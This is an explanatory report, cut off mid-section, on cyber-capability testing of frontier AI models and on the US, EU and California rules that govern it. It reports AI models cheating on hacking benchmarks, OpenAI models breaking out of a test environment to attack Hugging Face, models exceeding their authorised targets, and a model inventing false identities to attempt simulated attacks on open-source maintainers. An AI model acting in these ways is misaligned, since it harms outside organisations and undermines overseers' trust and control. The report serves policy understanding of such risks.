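# Rules for Testing Frontier AI Models against Cyber Misuse

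## How models are tested for hacking ability, and what kinds of rule apply

Governments and AI companies test whether the most capable AI models can break into computer systems, and how much they would help a person trying to do so. Sometimes a law requires a company to run these tests. More often, the company runs them under an agreement with a government body or under its own policy. The European Union, California and New York have passed relevant laws, while the US federal government has mostly relied on executive orders, agreements and public commitments. In 2026, models broke into the systems of real organisations during testing, although nobody had told them to.

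### Misuse and autonomous intrusion

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Each law sets its own threshold for what counts, often based on the amount of computation used in training. Because these models are general-purpose, one that drafts contracts can also look for security flaws, and fixing an error in a program takes similar skills to exploiting it. Developers often run these models as agents. They give the model a goal and access to a computer, and it enters commands, reads the output and continues, for hours if necessary.

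Cyber misuse means that a person uses a frontier AI model to attack computer systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides it into "uplift" and "autonomy". In uplift, the model helps a malicious user with parts of the attack, so that a skilled attacker works faster and a novice can make a start. In autonomy, a malicious user has the model carry out the whole attack, from scouting the target to reaching the goal.

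An autonomous intrusion occurs when a model enters a computer system without permission and no person told it to. The term can be confusing, because an attack can be fully automatic and still be misuse. For example, a criminal who names a victim in a one-sentence prompt has misused the model, even if the model carries out the rest of the attack by itself. It would be an autonomous intrusion if an engineer gave a model a practice exercise and the model entered another company's servers while working on it.

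To prevent misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse, filter customers' inputs and the model's outputs, check who the customers are, or keep the model off the market. Some of these precautions do not help when a model breaks into a system without anyone intending it. Customer checks and a delayed release, for example, have no effect when the only people instructing the model are the developer's own engineers, who want nothing illegal. The law has a similar difficulty, because a court can find a person who intended the break-in when a model is misused, but there may be no such person when the engineers asked for nothing illegal.

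### Five kinds of capability evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The easiest kind to run is a set of exam questions about security concepts and known types of flaw, which a computer can mark in minutes. A poor score is some evidence that a model is harmless, but a good score does little to establish whether it can carry out an attack. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's model answered general security questions with more than 85% accuracy. In practical exercises, however, it improved on its predecessors mostly on problems graded easy or very easy, and in one exercise it analysed a flaw correctly but never turned the analysis into a working attack.

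Capture-the-flag exercises come from security competitions. The organisers hide a string of characters, called the flag, in a practice system. Anyone who breaks in can read the flag and submit it, so marking is automatic. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these exercises. Liu and colleagues use Cybench to measure uplift because each exercise corresponds to a separate skill that a human attacker might want help with. The models they tested, none newer than January 2026, quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty exercises but failed those that needed extended planning.

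A model can capture a flag without hacking anything. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 exercises and audited every transcript. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the exercise honestly only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag out of the test system's own files. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

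Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software instead of puzzles. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit is often the hard part. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) took 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards between $10 and $30,485, and scored AI agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching them. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, patched 90% and exploited 32.5%. Separate scores are useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model, because they give some idea of what defenders would lose if the developer withheld it. However, the agent is given the flaw in the exploit tasks, while a real intruder usually has to find one and then get through a network of other machines.

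Some tests of hacking ability use simulated networks, also called cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, has built a series of them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the newest and hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger controls and no way in planted by its designers. Both OpenAI models named in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, never solved it.

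*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These limits weaken conclusions about attacks on a guarded company more than they weaken the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

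Long scenarios can also still separate models when short tasks no longer can. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside assessor Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on long scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was smaller on many single-skill tasks, where both models were already strong.

Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without the model's help, which is the most direct measure of how much the model would help someone misuse it. Krishna and colleagues at Amazon tested Nova 2.0 Lite in realistic practice labs, first alone, then with hints, then as an assistant to a human tester. They found a marginal gain in cloud security and placed the model below Amazon's critical threshold, which a model reaches if it lets a non-expert find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what public tools and research already allow. Such studies are slow, and their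 results depend on who takes part and how hard they try. They also don't measure what a model does when nobody wants an attack.

### ExploitGym, and what a score means

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) has become a standard exploit benchmark. University and Max Planck researchers designed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and provided access to models. It contains 898 flaws from real software: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

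For each flaw, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorized commands, and it must retrieve a hidden flag to show that the exploit worked. Because the agent could also get the flag through a shortcut, the attempt counts as a success only if an AI judge reads the transcript and confirms that the agent used the intended flaw.

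| Model | Flags captured | Successes, standard defences off | Successes that survived with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The main result, in the middle column, is that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). The two models captured nearly the same number of flags. The flag count also includes cases where the agent got in through a flaw other than the one in its instructions, which happened 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5. A researcher comparing models on a fixed task would count those cases as failures, though the machine's owner would still consider them break-ins.

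The researchers ran the main tests with common protections switched off. When they repeated the successful tasks with those protections on, most of the exploits stopped working. The same model therefore poses a greater risk to an outdated, badly configured computer than to a well-kept one.

Low scores need equal care, and it is safest to read any score as the minimum a model can do under the test's conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it often judged a flaw unusable and stopped early. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Each model had one attempt per task. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving more tasks after the first two. All the models' runs together, including the longer ones, solved 239 of the 898 flaws, but nobody knows how many of the 898 can be exploited at all, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

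Scores have risen a good deal since May. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported the highest score so far, 48.5%, for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI lifted the time limit for Astra and Sol, so the autumn scores are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' two-hour results, but the upward trend is clear.

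ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, grades how much damage an attacker can do with a given flaw on a scale of increasing harm. Mythos Preview reached the top level with 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 with one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench*, a far wider gap than on ExploitGym. By September, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those older flaws in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 flaws from the previous three months, and the model scored 39.0%. Part of the drop may be because Astra remembered the older flaws, and part may be because some of the new ones allow no full exploit.

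Even if all these numbers were exact, a count of successes would not show whether a release is safe, and Wang and colleagues warn that a higher score does not mean a safer model. When they ran GPT-5.5 again with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had taken any action. The same model therefore scores 120 or zero, depending on whether the customer's version has the filters on. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so this result does not show how well the filters would hold against someone determined to get round them. The ExploitGym scores that OpenAI lists for Anthropic's Fable models actually come from Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber, which has the highest score, went only to approved customers.

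The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is evidence about that model with its filters on, and much weaker evidence about what it or Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do without filters. This matters for an argument from sceptics that Epoch AI, a research group, discussed in June 2026. The sceptics suggested that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and yet launched without catastrophe.

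Companies that set their own release thresholds therefore describe abilities in words instead of fixing a score. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The policy still allows such a model to be released, but on different terms. Astra met the description, and OpenAI released it with extra safeguards and withheld its most advanced hacking abilities from ordinary users.

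### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the filters disabled, under special access programmes for security researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did the same with Zero Energy, and stresses in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not describe the models as released to the public. With the filters on, GPT-5.5 scored zero, which reflects the filters rather than the model's ability. Deciding how strong the safeguards must be requires estimating what the model can do without them. Attackers may find a way past the filters, thieves may steal the model, the developer may sell a less restricted version to trusted clients, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

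Even then the estimate may be too low, because the access programmes remove the outer filters but not the refusals that a model learned in training. This is why some models still declined tasks in ExploitGym. Developers can also reduce those refusals in their own laboratories.

The same step makes the test environment a hazard. Testers take a model that is good at getting past computer defences, remove the safeguards meant to stop it from attacking, give it a goal that requires an attack, and rely on computer defences to contain it. Containment is rarely complete, because agents need software to work with. ExploitGym's environment, for example, blocks outside connections except to a short list of sites for installing packages and tools. Some tasks may have no solution, and a model that finds the assigned route blocked will often look for another, as the unintended break-ins in ExploitGym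 and the cheating in Kouremetis's study show.

In July 2026, OpenAI models running ExploitGym with their safeguards off left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, by the programmer Willison (2026), recounts the incident. OpenAI later tested its ordinary safeguards and believes that they would have prevented the intrusion. If so, the filters against misuse had also served as containment, and switching them off for the test removed both protections.

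None of the five kinds of evaluation was designed to predict an autonomous intrusion, which depends on what a model does without being asked. They measure what it can do on request. After July, OpenAI built a test for this behaviour that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and the chance to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes staying within the scope set by researchers as an aim of that model's training.

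The zero deserves less weight than the 48%, because one break-out proves that a model can break out, while a clean record covers only the situations tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model's risks, acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also describes outside evaluations in which Astra invented false identities and attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left out these findings.

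### Public bodies and legal instruments

Five public bodies recur in the rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. UK AISI, a research organisation inside a British ministry, does similar work and is not a regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence for the United States and protects its most sensitive government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power and water defend their networks.

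A test result has no legal force of its own. The consequences of a result, or of refusing to test, depend on the kind of rule behind the test. The strongest kind is a statute, which binds every company within its scope. Examples include the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier developers. A company that breaks one of these laws faces financial penalties. The European Commission can impose a fine tied to worldwide turnover, and California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

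The EU supplements its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice that details how developers can meet the Act's general duties. A signatory that departs from the code commits no separate offence, but it must then show in another, less convenient way that it complies with the Act. It can be fined if it breaches the Act.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. A company that ignores one normally breaks no law unless the order draws on powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. The order of June 2, 2026, which led to a classified threshold for models' cyber abilities, is an executive order.

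Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a body such as CAISI access to a model, often before release, on terms they have both agreed. If the developer withdraws, the testing usually ends. A voluntary accord is even less binding. Companies make promises to the government and the public, and a company that breaks them risks embarrassment and perhaps stricter law later. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which makes some public promises slightly more enforceable, though a commitment to test a model for hacking ability would not fit easily under that power.

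An export-control letter lets the Commerce Department notify a single company that it needs a licence before it supplies a particular product abroad or, in some cases, to foreign nationals in the United States. The department needs no new statute or public consultation to send one. A breach can bring heavy fines and, if it is wilful, prison. The letter doesn't require anyone to test anything, so its quality depends on how well officials understand the tests that already exist. The US government has used export controls against a frontier model once, against Fable in June 2026. Willison had the impression that the government had not understood the difference between Fable and Mythos, which is that Fable is more likely to refuse to turn a flaw into an attack.

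## 2023 to 2025: the first duties to test, in the United States and the European Union

### Promises, an executive order and a veto

In July 2023, seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, before release, with help from outside experts. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The promises covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time. The companies did not specify how thoroughly they would test or what result would stop a release.

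Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required any company training a large enough model to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security around the weights and the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order specifically mentioned tests of whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry.

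The reporting duty began at 10²⁶ training operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), meaning the individual calculations computers perform to train a model. No publicly known model had used that many. The order also mainly required companies to report, so until the government issued its own testing guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to send.

That same week, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that named cybersecurity as an area of particular concern. Leading companies at the summit agreed that governments should test their next models before release. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to run these tests, and the two institutes are now called UK AISI and CAISI. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to set their own thresholds for when a model's risks would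 be intolerable, and to publish them. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. These were the first American testing agreements. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both rounds of testing included hacking tasks.

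California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that same August. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included cyber attacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

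President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the federal reporting duty. The testing agreements continued. When the EU's duties took effect that August, no American law required a developer to test a frontier model for hacking ability.

### When the EU presumes systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its testing duties cover only models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to abilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

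A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the provider, can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

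Computation is a convenient trigger because a company can calculate it before it has a finished model to test, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber outscored Astra on ExploitGym after extra tuning for security work, and tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training. The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly addresses the objection that Newsom raised in California, provided that someone identifies those models in time.

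The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold or add a criterion based on capability.

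The EU AI Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. But Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the Commission maintains the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

### The four duties of Article 55

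Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Providers must record these tests and use them to find and reduce systemic risks.

The second duty is to assess and mitigate systemic risks to the EU. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a copy of the article, shows that the duty covers risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use, so a company cannot meet it by testing the finished product alone.

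The provider must also keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. It must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. This last duty concerns attacks on the company, such as the theft of a model's weights, while the duty to mitigate risk covers what the model might do to other people's computers.

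Article 55 does not list tests, set a pass mark or give a reporting deadline in days. A company and a regulator could disagree about what is "adequate" or "undue". Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

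### Cyber offence and loss of control

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and harmful manipulation. The first two concern hacking by AI.

Cyber offence means the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. A model contributes to this risk by making attacks much easier for malicious people to start, or much more damaging. The Code's examples include automating the search for vulnerabilities and the writing of exploits.

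Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a model deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, and copying or improving itself.

An autonomous intrusion does not fit neatly under either definition. The first mostly covers helping malicious people, and a break-in at one company may not be large in scale. The second could apply to a model that ignores the limits of its task, but the engineers may still be able to switch the model off at any moment.

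A less prominent part of the Code comes closer, listing "lawlessness" among the possible sources of systemic risk. This means a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Signatories must test a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. A company that took these provisions seriously in 2025 had good reason to check whether its model would attack systems outside its assigned task.

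### What an evaluation must include

A signatory must run a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and assesses the model again. During development it also runs lighter tests at points it sets in advance, for example each time training passes a certain amount of computation.

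The full assessment requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code suggests methods ranging from question sets and benchmarks to human uplift studies, but leaves the choice to the company. Some of the testing must be open-ended, with testers looking for behaviour that nobody predicted. The results must be sound, reproducible and a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company that used a practice network with no security team watching it, for example, would need to explain how the results apply to real networks.

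Testers must also try to bring out what the model can do, using at least as much skill and effort as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. If those scenarios include a professional criminal group, one quick attempt per task with a basic prompt would not be enough. Testers must also allow for the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms.

The testing team must have suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must also test whether people can get round the safeguards, to the extent that its case for release depends on them. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for this work for most risks and methods.

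The Code leaves each signatory to define its own risk tiers for cyber offence, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. The Seoul commitments worked in much the same way, but under the Code the company must justify its decision to a regulator.

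In a Model Report to the AI Office, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and compares the model with its safeguards on to the model at full ability. The report also includes every evaluation result relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only its best transcripts.

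A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, although the office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The office has no veto before release, so a company can launch a model on the day the report arrives, and any objection will come afterwards.

### Outside evaluators

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test the model before release. The evaluators must be independent of the company in finance, operations and management, and they need expertise in the risk they are testing. The company must give them enough access, information and time to do the work properly.

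The Code allows two exceptions. Under one, a company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and pose no materially different risk. This exception is unlikely to help with a new flagship model, which a company normally releases because it is more capable than the last one.

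The other exception applies if the company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model. This exception is probably easier to abuse, because the company judges who is qualified. However, it must justify the lack of an outside evaluator in its Model Report, so the AI Office can see how hard the company searched.

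Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible conduct. It normally cannot use its disclosure policy to delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, though a longer delay is possible if, for example, publishing would make the risk materially worse. These protections matter in security research because companies have sometimes threatened legal action over unwelcome findings.

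### The security goal for model weights

Signatories must also set what the Code calls a Security Goal, which states which attackers they intend to keep out. It must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code defines the outside attackers as an operation comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They have major attack infrastructure of their own but start with no access to the company.

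That roughly describes a well-organised criminal group. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, but the Code does not name states as attackers that every company must plan for. It does require companies to protect against "other expected threat actors", taking into account how capable their models are and will soon become. A company whose model can write exploits for well-defended software would find it hard to argue that no government would try to steal it.

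The required protections apply wherever the weights are stored or used. A company must encrypt the weights, keep a register of every device that holds them, limit the number of people who can access them, and review that access at least every six months. A model is exempt if it is weaker than one whose weights are already free to download, since a thief would gain little.

Insiders in this definition include AI models. One of the listed protections is to run models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy their own weights out of the company. Sandboxes also help keep models away from other people's systems, but that is not their stated purpose here. The security commitment is about unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so it does not clearly cover a model that breaks into another company without moving its own weights, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

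### Reporting deadlines

For serious incidents, the Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with a reporting deadline in days, which depends on the harm that the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber attacks and the copying of weights by an intruder or by the model itself | 5 days |
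| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the incident. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

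The first report covers what happened, which model was involved, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers less inclined to delay.

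The five-day class has a weakness, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no separate entry for a cybersecurity breach. The definition lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights duties, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority in a conflict. A company could therefore argue that a break-in that exposed some data but damaged nothing was not a serious incident. The counterargument is that the Code was written to fill in this kind of detail, and that a signatory has accepted its list. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

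Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no deadline in days. A company may still have to update its Model Report if a near miss undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The European Commission's list of signatories of the Code had 21 names in September 2026. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and many smaller companies that are unlikely to have a systemic-risk model. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

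A provider that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, and must propose its own means of doing so for the Commission to assess. Its method may be better than the Code's, and the Code accepts alternatives that work at least as well, but the provider runs the risk that the Commission will disagree that its method is adequate. A signatory can instead rely on the Code to show compliance, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty.

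Signing the Code does not give a company full protection. By its own terms, the Code is a guide, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code also gives the AI Office something specific to check, because a missed five-day deadline is easier to establish than an "undue" delay. The Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

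### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the biggest developers.

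The office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn from the EU market or recalled. For a company with many European customers, that could cost more than a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that this power is one of the Act's strongest tools, but that a provider can respond that it has shut down the model and moved on to another. A recall would also do little about a model that the company runs only in its own laboratory.

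By early December 2026, the only known uses of these powers were requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked how companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release.

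On September 11, after reports about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had broken into other organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation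 and monitoring of how models are used. Those are the same subjects as in August, so she may have meant the same letters. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the office has found a violation.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, did not change this timetable. According to the European Commission, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent. Neither change affects the four duties of Article 55.

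Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the Code had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. They pointed to UK AISI, which pays technical staff unusually well for government and recruits them from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company insider may well be the first to tell the office that a test has gone wrong.

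## September 2025 to 2026: California and New York write company practice into law

A year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower bill from the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. They recommended that companies manage the risks of their own models and disclose how they did it, and that others check the companies' claims, an approach they called "trust but verify". SB 53 does much more to require disclosure than to have the claims checked.

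### Which developers SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so the total for a version tuned for security work includes the computation used to train the original model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, so coverage begins with training rather than release.

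A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report when they release a frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under that clause.

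California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions still fit, but legislators would have to amend the law to change them.

### The published framework and the release report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it approaches ten subjects, several of which bear directly on hacking. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them, what protections it adds as a result, and how it reviews the tests and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also explain how it protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and manages risks from internal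 use, including the risk of a model getting around the company's oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why it made the change within 30 days.

Many companies already had such documents, partly because of promises they made in Seoul in 2024. But under SB 53, a company that departs from its own framework breaks California law. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it is following the framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

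When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

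A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. The law counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the sharing is mainly for development or evaluation. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

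### No required test and no pass mark

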